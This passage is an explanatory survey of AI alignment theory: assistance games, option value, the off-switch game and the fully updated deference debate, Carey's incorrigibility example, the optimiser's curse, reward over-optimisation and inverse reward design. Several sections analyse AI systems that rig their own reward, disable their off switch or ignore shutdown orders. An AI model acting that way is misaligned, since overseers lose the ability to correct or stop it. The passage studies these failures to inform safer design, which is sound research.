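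Unriggability is a weaker condition, because it fixes only the average of the reward functions the agent might end up with. The third case meets it, since either parent is equally likely to say "banker", but the agent still learns from the wrong person. In a more extreme example, a coin toss decides which side an agent will play at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, the agent can change the reward so that it is rewarded for losing instead. The process is unriggable because the chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, but the agent still makes the change, since losing on purpose is easier than winning.

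An agent that maximises its expected reward under an unriggable process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse than another under every candidate reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that if a process is riggable, some relabelling of its reward functions would lead the agent to choose such a policy.

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to define the reward by what would have happened under a fixed default policy. They give the example of an agent instructed to follow a reward function written in an envelope. The agent can't change the function if people wrote it an hour ago, but it can write its own if they will write it in an hour. If the instruction instead refers to what they would have written had they never switched the agent on, the agent learns nothing about its task by writing in the envelope. The difficulty is that designers have to define terms such as "asking"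 and "parent" precisely in advance. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

An assistance game meets the condition if the user's preferences are fixed and the assistant correctly models how its behaviour affects the user's answers. Javdani and colleagues took such a precaution by updating the robot's belief only from the user's inputs. If the robot had counted its own movements as evidence, moving towards a likely object would have made that object seem even more likely.

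An assistant needs the same care when choosing questions. Suppose a sea trip is worth 10 to a user who wants the sea, a mountain trip is worth 5 to a user who wants the mountains, and the probabilities of these preferences are still 0.6 and 0.4. A neutral question is worth 8 on average, before subtracting the penalty for asking. A leading question, such as "You'd prefer the sea, wouldn't you?", gets a yes from everyone. An assistant that predicts the yes but still treats it as proof that the user wants the sea expects to earn 10, so it asks the leading question and earns 6 on average. An assistant that knows the yes carries no information values the leading question at 6 and asks the neutral one.

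## When should an assistant wait, keep options open or accept being stopped?

An assistant can sometimes learn what a user wants just by waiting. Suppose the user in the holiday example will mention the sea or the mountains before departure, but the assistant has to buy a ticket today. An ordinary ticket to the sea is worth 6 on average. A ticket that the assistant can exchange for one to the mountains reduces the value of the holiday by 1.

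A fixed-belief policy treats the odds as constant, so it gives no value to the option to exchange and rates the exchangeable ticket at 5. The ticket is actually worth 9, because the user always gets the right holiday. If the user mentions their choice in time only with probability p, the exchangeable ticket is worth 5 + 4p, which is more than 6 when p is above one quarter.

### Option value

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, studied decisions about land and showed that the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for delaying an irreversible choice. Suppose a forest would earn 60 in each of two periods if cleared for farming. Left as forest, it is worth 40 in the first period. In the second, it is worth 150 if it turns out to contain something valuable, which has a probability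 of 0.4, and 10 otherwise, for an average of 66. The forest can't be restored once cleared, but its value will be known before the second period begins.

| Choice now | First period | Second period, fixed belief | Second period, with learning | Total, fixed belief | Total, with learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 | 120 |
| Keep | 40 | 66 | 96 | 106 | 136 |

A planner with a fixed belief compares the two choices' average values for the second period, 60 and 66, and picks the one worth 66. A planner who expects to learn the forest's value first will keep it if it is worth 150 and clear it otherwise, which averages 0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 60 = 96. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines option value as the difference between the two planners' averages, here 96 − 66 = 30. It can't be negative, because a planner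 can always ignore what they learn. The fixed-belief planner values clearing correctly but undervalues keeping the forest, so the error always favours the irreversible choice. Fisher admits to having made this mistake, along with "generations of benefit/cost analysts".

The benefit of waiting still has to outweigh the loss from delay. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the rule of investing irreversibly only when the loss from deferring exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. Keeping the forest loses 20 in the first period and gains 36 over farming in the second.

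Investment theorists use a slightly different measure, the gain over the best plan that ignores learning. That gain is only 16 here, because clearing at once is already worth 120. Fisher argued that the two measures are the same, but his derivation cancels terms that are equal only if both planners would keep the forest. Traeger (2014) distinguishes the measures in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, treating the earlier measure as the value of learning if one preserves and the investment theorists' measure as the net value of preserving.

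People seem to respond to the prospect of learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) found that laboratory subjects who expected more information took more reversible positions. The importance of this prospect varies widely among the cases reviewed in OECD's *Quasi-option value*. A study of Costa Rican forests found that option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than the way benefits to the rest of the world were counted. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of giving up a year's chance to learn was more than 75% of the average amount people would pay.

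The case for waiting weakens in several situations. If no new information will arrive, option value is zero. Waiting can also do irreversible damage, as when a government delays cutting emissions while it studies the climate. Charlier shows in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* that the case for waiting can fail when only the irreversible act produces the information, as with the release of genetically modified organisms.

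When the choice is how much to commit, expecting to learn more can favour a larger commitment. A firm that buys machines now and hires workers once it knows the price of its product may want extra machines so it can expand further if the price is high. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, say this case fits the usual rule that expecting to learn favours flexibility, if flexibility is defined more broadly. They consider the true exceptions special and probably unimportant in practice.

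### Which options to keep

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered people who choose a menu now and pick one item from it later. Someone who is sure of their tastes values a menu at the worth of its best item, so further items add nothing. Kreps showed that if someone prefers a combined menu to each of its parts, one can describe their choices as those of a person unsure of their future tastes. In the notation used so far, a menu M is worth

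Σᵢ pᵢ × (the highest Rᵢ(x) among the items x in M).

The holiday example, with a compromise worth 7, shows how this differs from ranking single options.

| Menu | If the user wants A (0.6) | If the user wants B (0.4) | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Compromise | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Plan A and compromise | 10 | 7 | 8.8 |
| Plans A and B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| All three | 10 | 10 | 10 |

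The compromise is the best single option, but it adds nothing to a menu that already contains both plans. An assistant that expects to learn should therefore keep the options that are best under some reward function, even if their average is low. Plan B, for example, has the lowest average of the three but belongs on the best two-item menu.

However, menu choices don't provide a common scale for different values. Someone who thought plan B half as likely relative to A, but cared twice as much about getting it, would still rank every menu in the same order.

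### Waiting for the real instructions

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, extend this reasoning to an assistant that acts over many steps. In their delayed-specification assistance game, the human reveals the true reward function at a random time, and the assistant can learn nothing about it before then. They compare the assistant to a taxi driver between fares, who benefits from waiting near many likely customers.

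Let V̄(s) be the average, over the belief, of the most the assistant could earn from state s if it knew the reward function. The expected return is then the average over t of

R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗ⁻¹R̄(sₜ₋₁) + γᵗV̄(sₜ).

Before time t, only the mean reward function R̄ matters. The last term depends on how well the assistant could serve each possible reward function from its position at time t. The best policy gives up some mean reward early on if doing so improves that position enough.

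This is usually a hard problem with a hidden state, but it becomes an ordinary planning problem if the human has the same probability p of revealing the reward function at every step. Turner and colleagues prove that the assistant should then act as if its reward in state s were

(1 − p)R̄(s) + pV̄(s),

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ.

Suppose an assistant is at a crossroads where one road leads to the sea and the other to the mountains, and it can't come back from either. Each turn in the place the user wants earns 1, and every other turn earns 0. The user wants the sea with probability 0.6, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An assistant that knew the right place could earn 9 from the crossroads, while one already at the sea can expect 6. The formula gives a reward per turn of 9p at the crossroads and 0.6 + 5.4p at the sea. Waiting is therefore better when p is above one sixth, which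 means an expected wait of less than six turns. If p is lower, the assistant should go to the sea. As p approaches zero, the rule reduces to maximising the mean reward.

The researchers also tested whether a known method for avoiding side effects does well by this standard. They compared an agent that pursued only its stated goal with a cautious agent that was also penalized for actions that changed how well it could pursue 20 randomly generated goals. Each run lasted 20 steps, and the researchers scored the agents as if they had learned the true reward function at step 10.

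In one small grid world, an agent could reach its goal by pushing a crate permanently into a corner. The cautious agent scored higher under 78% of 1,000 random reward functions. In a second world, where the side effect was bumping into a moving person, it scored higher under only 49%, and the researchers could not explain the difference. When the true reward function penalised the side effect, the cautious agent led by 472 points in the first world and 495 in the second. Under the exact opposite reward function, it trailed by only 2 and 20. The large leads are weak evidence, because the cautious agent was designed to avoid these side effects.

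In this model, the user's message arrives on schedule whatever the assistant does. Turner and colleagues warn that outside the model, an assistant might prevent people from correcting it so that it can keep pursuing its current goal. So it also matters whose options an assistant keeps open.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask in *The Off-Switch Game* when an assistant would choose to leave people able to stop it. The assistant can take an action at once, bypassing human control, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the assistant off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the uncertainty as a first move by Nature, which picks the action's worth. Only the human sees the result.

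Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. A human who always decides correctly allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so deferring to that human has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The gain of 4 is the value of the information in the human's decision.

A fixed-belief policy misses this gain because it treats a press of the switch like a power cut, with a 40% chance of happening whether the action is good or bad. It therefore values deferring at 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, less than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an assistant that models the human this way never has a positive reason to defer, while one that expects the human to decide correctly always does, provided it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

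Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever kind of action it is, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10(1 − e) − 0.4 × 10e = 6 − 10e.

This is more than 2 when e is below 0.4. An assistant acting on its own guess is wrong 40% of the time, so it should defer whenever the human is wrong less often than that. With equal stakes, it should defer whenever the human's error rate is lower than its own, whatever its level of confidence.

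| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect human | Highest error rate at which deferring still wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

An assistant that is confident and correct can have good reason not to defer. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

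People also tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. To allow for this, the paper lets the probability of permission rise smoothly with the action's worth. If the assistant's belief about that worth is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over its best alternative is

σ² × (average slope of the permission curve) − |μ| × (chance that the human overrules the assistant's best guess).

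The slope measures how strongly the human's decision depends on what the action is worth. If the slope is zero, as with a toddler pressing buttons at random, only the loss remains. A responsive human is more useful when the action's worth is more uncertain.

A designer could exploit this by making the assistant less certain than the evidence warrants. But in the paper's simulations, the assistant produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Forcing it to defer more reduced that value more when it had more actions to choose from.

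### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that an assistant will outgrow this reason to defer. The off-switch game leaves out the option of disabling the switch, learning more about what people want, and deciding later. If the assistant's later judgement would be wrong with probability f, this option is worth 6 − 10f, not counting any losses from learning, while deferring is worth 6 − 10e. An assistant that expects to become a better judge than the human would therefore disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources of information can create this incentive.

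Learning also changes how the assistant interprets an attempt to stop it. Suppose the human errs 5% of the time. If the assistant thinks the action has a 60% chance of being good, an attempt to press the switch lowers that to 7%, so the assistant agrees to stop. If the assistant has already become 99% sure, the same attempt lowers the probability only to 84%. The assistant still estimates that acting is worth 6.8, so it concludes that the human has made a mistake.

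Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection with a case where people take over the work after a shutdown. Suppose the assistant has two equally likely theories of what people want, and serving one does nothing for the other. On its own, it can expect to achieve half of what is possible, so it should hand over if people would achieve more than half. With a thousand such theories, it should hand over if people would achieve more than 0.1%. But if the assistant can first find out which theory is right, it can expect to achieve nearly everything, so it should hand over only if people would also achieve nearly everything.

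Some uncertainty about human values may remain that no evidence can resolve. Once only this uncertainty is left, the assistant has no reason to defer, because maximising the mean reward is then the best policy. An assistant that foresees this also has a reason to protect itself from shutdown now.

In an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published, Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*, replied in part that continuing to observe is itself an action of uncertain worth, since it might use scarce resources or block a railway line. Suppose observing is worth 6, but has a 5% chance of being harmful and worth −50 instead. Its average value is 3.2 if the off switch is disabled and 5.7 if a human would stop the assistant in the harmful case. This reply depends on the human knowing something about the harm that the assistant can't find out more easily by other means. Yudkowsky answered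 that an assistant stops exploring once it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain.

Russell also argued that the objection relies on the assistant giving the true reward function no probability. If the assistant gives it some probability (an assumption called realizability) and the evidence singles it out, a fully informed assistant resists being stopped only when stopping would be bad for the user. Even a slightly wrong reward function might be good enough, if maximising it gave people 99.9% of what they could have had. This reply depends on both realizability and evidence that can identify the true reward function, but choices alone can't identify the relative scale of different values.

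Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is probably much simpler than a full description of them. But he expects that any rule anyone can now state would lead to an average reward function far from what people value, even after the assistant had seen all the evidence. The assistant would then resist attempts to correct the rule. *Astral Codex Ten* concludes that the two disagree mainly about whether an assistant could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing can correct.

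Deference could also last a long time if people keep learning things that the assistant doesn't know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even an assistant that knows someone's values perfectly may not know a fact that makes its plan disastrous. That gives it a reason to keep the switch working, but only while it expects people to notice such facts before it does. The assistant uses its own belief to judge how reliable people are, so a designer who suspects that the belief is wrong can't count on the assistant's calculation to preserve the switch.

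## What if the true values are missing from the belief?

Suppose the holiday assistant starts with even odds on two kinds of user. A user who wants the sea picks a beach photo over a mountain photo two times in three, and a user who wants the mountains does so one time in three. The actual user wants to stay at home and picks photos at random. Each beach photo doubles the odds in favour of the sea, and each mountain photo halves them. After 100 choices, there is a 48% chance that the assistant is more than 99% sure that the user wants one of the two trips. After 1,000 choices, the chance is 82%. If the choices went on forever, the assistant would keep switching between being almost sure that the user wants the sea and being almost sure that the user wants the mountains.

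Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero, so this assistant never considers staying at home. An assistant that gave that possibility even 1% at the start would typically become almost sure of it within a few hundred choices. Many guarantees about Bayesian learning depend on realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski calls this assumption unrealistic because an agent is a small part of a world much more complicated than any belief it can write down.

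The robot also needs a correct model of how people act. In Lazarski and Fisac's block-building task, the conventional robot included the true goal among the possibilities but could stay unsure of it, because it ignored people's attempts to signal.

### Mixtures and calibration

A slightly wrong reward function is dangerous to maximise because a wide search tends to find the options where the error is largest. Demski argues that averaging several such functions produces another slightly wrong function. The average may be closer to the truth and so stay safe under a wider search, but a wide enough search can still find its errors. Even if the true function is among those averaged, it can get too little weight to affect the choice.

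One participant in the discussion replied that the true function needn't be on the list, as long as each plan it would rule out gets a low score from at least one candidate. Demski answered that high scores from the other candidates can outweigh the low one. The participant's argument therefore supports giving each candidate a veto more than it supports averaging.

Demski's minimum requirement is calibration, which means that no systematic correction would improve the assistant's estimates. Suppose options that the assistant scores above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner would notice this, lower those scores and perhaps choose an option scored at 0.989 instead. A Bayesian learner might never do so if none of its hypotheses allows for inflated high scores. Even a calibrated learner can't learn to correct its scores for extreme options it has rarely tried.

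Armstrong replied that one can make realizability true by definition. In his approach, a specified process constructs a person's preferences from observations and "normative assumptions" about how to interpret them. The correct preferences are whatever the process produces, so a large enough set of candidates must contain them. Demski still preferred methods that don't assume realizability, partly because people may not have an exact utility function.

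Armstrong's approach removes the gap between the belief and the definition, but the definition can still be wrong. If a user were defined as wanting whichever place they pick most often in photos, the belief would contain the "correct" answer, but the user would still end up on a trip they didn't want.

### The optimiser's curse

The option with the highest score tends to be worth less than its score, even when the scores are right on average. Suppose 100 options are all worth 0, and each score has an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 2.5, because the assistant has picked the option with the largest upward error. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives 0.85 for three options and around 2 for 30. With a million options, the highest score is about 4.9.

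The effect shrinks when some options really are better than others. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives these results for three options with evenly spaced true values.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Chance of choosing the best | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

Their original paper had put the disappointment at a gap of 1 at only 0.22, because of an error in the simulation.

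The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the curse inflates the estimate but doesn't necessarily lead to a bad decision. If all the scores are equally noisy, the option with the highest score is still the best bet. But an assistant also uses its estimates to decide whether to act at all. If it expects 2.5 from its highest-scoring plan, it will turn down a safe alternative worth 1, and will undervalue asking the user or leaving the off switch working.

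The Bayesian remedy is to shrink each score towards what is normal for such options. If true values follow a bell curve with mean m and variance τ², and the errors have variance σ², the corrected estimate is

m + (score − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

When all 100 options are worth 0, τ² is 0 and every corrected estimate is 0, which is right. If τ and σ are both 1, the highest of the 100 scores averages about 3.5. The correction halves this to about 1.8, which is the chosen option's average true value.

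Shrinking can also change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. In an example from the comments on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, one box has a reliable label of 50 coins, and nine others have labels that may be wrong by up to 20. The highest of the nine labels is 60, but all nine boxes contain 45. Those labels average 48.6 and vary no more than we would expect from errors alone, so shrinking brings all nine estimates close to 48.6, and the reliable box has the highest estimate.

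This correction depends on having the right values of m, τ and σ. If the options are equal but the assistant assumes that τ is 1, it corrects 2.5 only to 1.25. Shrinking can also go too far. In simulations in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), a Bayesian estimate got worse as true effects grew larger than its prior assumed, while the uncorrected estimate got better. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) argues that some shrinkage is necessary whenever people focus on striking results, but adds that the Bayesian version relies on a correct prior. Demski once claimed that Bayesian reasoning solves this problem, but withdrew the claim for the same reason.

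The formula also treats errors as independent noise. If every score leaves out the same harm, the highest-scoring options may be the most harmful ones. Shrinking all the scores by the same proportion doesn't change their ranking.

### When the reward function leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a robot whose reward function counts only some of the attributes people care about. People want more of every attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs. The robot can always increase its reward by moving resources from an omitted attribute to one that counts, so if it settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there.

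One of their examples is a content recommendation system. Its true value is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can total at most 100. The designers reward only ad revenue and engagement quality. Suppose none of the four can go below 0, and the system starts with some resources unused.

| Stage | Ad revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Rewarded total | True total |
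|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 5 | 8 | 18 |
| Unused resources run out | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

A belief over many reward functions gives no protection if they all omit diversity and well-being, because their mean omits them too.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, welfare eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the reward function counts. The first is that going far enough in any direction leads to a world that is either impossible or worse than that level, as can happen when each attribute brings diminishing returns. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

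Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that these conditions don't show that welfare falls in a particular case. If all four attributes had started at 3, the true total would have risen from 12 to 14.1, because diversity and well-being can't go below 0. The conditions also exclude any utility function with a lowest possible value, although optimisation can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

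Under a different condition, proposed by Neth, an omitted attribute matters so much that every possible state where it is at its minimum is worse than the present. The example in the table meets this condition. With no diversity, the true total can't exceed 17.3, so a system that starts at 18 must end up worse.

Designers could make the robot leave the omitted attributes as they are. In the table, it would stop at 20, the best possible total. But designers would have to protect a large set of attributes that they may not be able to list. People could instead keep updating the reward function so that it counts whatever matters most at the time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this improves welfare if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the robot might be wasteful, the policy with the best worst case is to switch it off immediately.

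Neth replies that people use incomplete measures because they can't measure everything, so they may not know which attributes to add. A less demanding policy is to stop whenever things seem to be getting worse overall. This requires only a rough sense of whether welfare is rising or falling, but it doesn't guarantee the best outcome.

### When the assistant ignores an order to stop

These remedies work only if the robot lets people stop or redirect it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how, in an assistance game (CIRL), an error in the reward function can remove the robot's reason to let them.

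In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The two values of θ are equally likely. The human knows θ and recommends an action, but the robot chooses which one to take. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, so the robot thinks the risky action is worth 54 when θ is 1.

The faulty robot rates the risky action as better whatever θ is. It therefore treats a recommendation to play safe as one of the human's rare slips and learns nothing about θ from it. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, it loses 50. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average result is −1.05.

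Adding a shutdown order before the harm occurs doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores that order too. If designers hard-code the robot to obey it, the human can get an average of 0.9 by always recommending the safe action and then ordering a shutdown if the robot disobeys. But the faulty robot will avoid the situation in which the order works if it can. Designers could try to make the robot indifferent to shutdown by giving it the same reward for shutting down as it expects for carrying on. In Carey's examples, this works if avoiding the order slightly lowers the robot's expected reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly raises that reward.

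The proofs in favour of deference in the off-switch game don't apply here, because they assume that the robot draws correct conclusions from the evidence. The faulty robot is uncertain about θ and has the right prior for it. But it translates θ into reward incorrectly, and learning θ can't correct that error.

Carey also considers a safeguard in which the robot follows orders for a trial period, then defers permanently if its model has predicted them badly. This can detect some errors, but not all. A robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one could predict every order perfectly during the trial, then always perform the bad action. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, so that stopping the robot doesn't depend on its beliefs. The robot must also have no incentive to disable the module, and Carey leaves open how to achieve that.

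### Over-optimising a learned reward model

Chatbot training is usually a form of certainty equivalence, because it relies on a single learned reward model. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained small reward models on the judgements of a larger "gold" model, which stood in for people. As they optimised chatbots harder against the small models, the gold score first rose, then levelled off or fell. Larger reward models and more data made the fall less steep.

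Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found such a rise and fall in 19.3% of experiments in small simulated environments. In their explanation, the visit counts that policies can produce form a shape with flat faces and corners. Because expected return is linear in these counts, optimisation pushes the policy towards a corner. Optimising a roughly correct reward function increases the true reward at first, but when the policy reaches a face, it may turn towards a corner where the true reward is lower.

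Work from 2026 relates the limit to the amount of data. In the model of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If training moves the chatbot a distance K from its original behaviour, using M comparisons, the average true reward can rise by at most

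σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The data limit arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about the rest. The best of n draws from a bell curve is at most √(2 log n) standard deviations above average, so extra data helps very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

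They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. Each reward model picked the best of up to 8,192 responses, and they recorded the highest gold score it reached at any number of responses. A curve based on √(log M) explained 95% to 99% of the variation in that peak. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on log M fit about equally well, so the results support slow growth more firmly than the exact formula.

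Once K exceeds the data limit, the formula doesn't guarantee any further gain from more optimisation, but it also doesn't imply that the true reward must fall. In the proof that gains of this order are achievable, the reward model scores each response at its correct average given the data, and optimising such a model harder can't lower the average true reward. The falls seen in practice therefore come from reward models whose scores aren't correct averages. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) studies a similar model with a misspecified objective, and Aouad and colleagues summarise its result as a high probability of catastrophe when the range of outcomes is large.

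The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports over-optimisation both in methods that train directly on comparisons and in methods that only select among finished responses. So removing the separate reward model, or leaving the chatbot's training unchanged, is not enough to prevent over-optimisation.

Collecting new comparisons as the chatbot changes helps. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the cycle four times, each time gathering judgements on the latest chatbot's responses and training a new reward model. After one round, hard optimisation drove the gold score below zero. After four rounds, the score stayed positive at the same distance from the original chatbot, especially when the reward model was trained on data from all rounds. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation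 remained after the fourth. The chatbot had only 410 million parameters, and a gold model again made the judgements in place of people, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current systems.

The best results came from restarting each round with the original chatbot. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's chatbot, it over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover, even though each round used a new reward model.

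## What do worst-case rules protect against, and what do they cost?

A worst-case rule needs a list of possible reward functions but no probabilities for them. Maximin chooses the option whose worst case is best. Minimax regret chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best available one under the same reward function. This table applies both rules to the holiday example, with a fair coin toss between the two plans as an added option.

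| Option | If the user wants A | If the user wants B | Worst reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Plan B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Coin toss | 5 on average | 5 on average | 5 | 5 |
| Compromise | m | m | m | 10 − m |
| Ask, then do as told | 10 − c | 10 − c | 10 − c | c |

If the assistant can't ask, under either rule it chooses the compromise when m is above 5 and the coin toss when m is below 5. Neither rule uses the odds, so the choice is the same at 60–40 and 99–1. With m = 5.5 and odds of 99–1, the assistant chooses the compromise, worth 5.5, although plan A averages 9.9. With m below 5 at the same odds, the coin toss sends a user who almost certainly wants the sea to the mountains half the time. Both rules also make the assistant ask too readily. With m = 5.5, it asks whenever c is below 4.5, while an assistant that maximises the average at 99–1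 asks only when c is below 0.1.

In return, these rules protect values that averaging would ignore. In the earlier example with seven candidates, averaging chose an option worth nothing under the true candidate. Maximin instead chooses a coin toss between that option and the one that is best under the true candidate, because the coin toss scores 0.5 under all seven. This raises the score under the true candidate from 0 to half of the highest possible, and lowers the average only from 0.6 to 0.5.

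The two rules can disagree when one possible user is hard to please. Suppose a mountain trip is worth only 4 to the user who wants the mountains, the compromise is worth 3 to either user, and the assistant has to pick one plan outright. Maximin picks the compromise because its worst reward, 3, is the highest of any plan. But minimax regret picks plan A, because a user who wants the mountains would get only 4 less from it than from their favorite plan, while a user who wants the sea would get 7 less from the compromise than from theirs.

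### A written reward as evidence

A designer who writes a reward function usually has particular situations in mind, and the function can be badly wrong elsewhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who tests a robot on grass and dirt, rewards it for reaching a target quickly, and never thinks of lava. A robot that takes this function literally may drive through lava to save time. The paper proposes a robot that instead treats the function as evidence about what the designer wants.

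The reward for a path is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. Let w be a possible set of true weights, and let φ̃ be the average features of the behaviour that the designer's function produces in the training world. The robot's belief is

P(w | designer's function) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Here w·φ̃ is the true reward that the designer's function would have earned in training, and β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every function the designer could have written. Without Z(w), the robot would favour weights that make all behaviour look good.

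The training world has no lava, so the weight on lava affects neither the exponential nor Z(w), and seeing the designer's function doesn't change the robot's belief about lava. The robot knows that the designer prefers dirt to grass and that it has learned nothing about lava.

Computing Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible function. The researchers tried two approximations. One uses a sample of functions, and the other applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if the robot had watched β demonstrations of the behaviour in training.

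A robot with this belief may still cross the lava. Suppose it considers weights of −10, 0 and +10 on a lava square equally likely, and crossing the square saves 4 points of travel. The mean weight is 0, so a robot that maximises mean reward takes the shortcut. The researchers therefore have the robot draw a sample of weights from the belief and choose the path with the best worst case over the sample. The shortcut's worst case is a net loss of 6 points (−10 + 4), so the robot goes round.

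They tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured how often the robot entered lava. In one simple version, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. In another, two sensors gave matching readings throughout training, but on the test maps one sensor's readings for lava matched the target and the other's matched grass. The robot reliably avoided lava in both versions, while a robot that followed the designer's function literally entered it much more often.

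Two harder versions described each square with 50 numbers and had no lava feature. The designer's function gave 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When the researchers fitted this function directly to the numbers, using 1,000 examples of each familiar terrain, results were close to those in the simple versions. When they first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, every method did worse, partly because the classifier could label lava as a target.

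### Per-step minima and baselines

A worst-case planner can take the minimum across reward functions for a whole path or separately at each step. Suppose one sampled reward function gives lava −10 and ice +10, and another gives the reverse. A path that crosses one square of each scores 0 under both functions, so the whole-path minimum is 0. But a planner that takes the minimum at each step counts −10 for the lava and −10 for the ice, so it scores the path at −20, which is lower than the score either function gives it.

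The per-step version nevertheless did substantially better in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest this is because the robot has only a limited sample. The whole-path version needs a single sampled function that gives every dangerous terrain a low value, while the per-step version can use a different function for each terrain. The extra pessimism may compensate for a poor approximation of the robot's belief. The researchers chose the planner by testing it on the two simple problems, so those results may overstate how well it works.

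Maximin also depends on where each reward function has its zero, even though moving the zero doesn't change anyone's preferences. If the assistant measures the holiday plans relative to plan B, plan A is worth 10 or −10, plan B is worth 0 to either user, and the compromise is worth m or m − 10. Plan B then has the best worst case, however likely each user is. If the assistant measures everything relative to plan A, plan A has the best worst case instead.

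Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reward baselines. Assigning zero reward to the starting position makes a very uncertain robot stay there. Assigning zero reward to the average features from training makes it fall back on familiar behaviour. The third baseline scores a path relative to the other paths available under the same reward function. The training baseline did best, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

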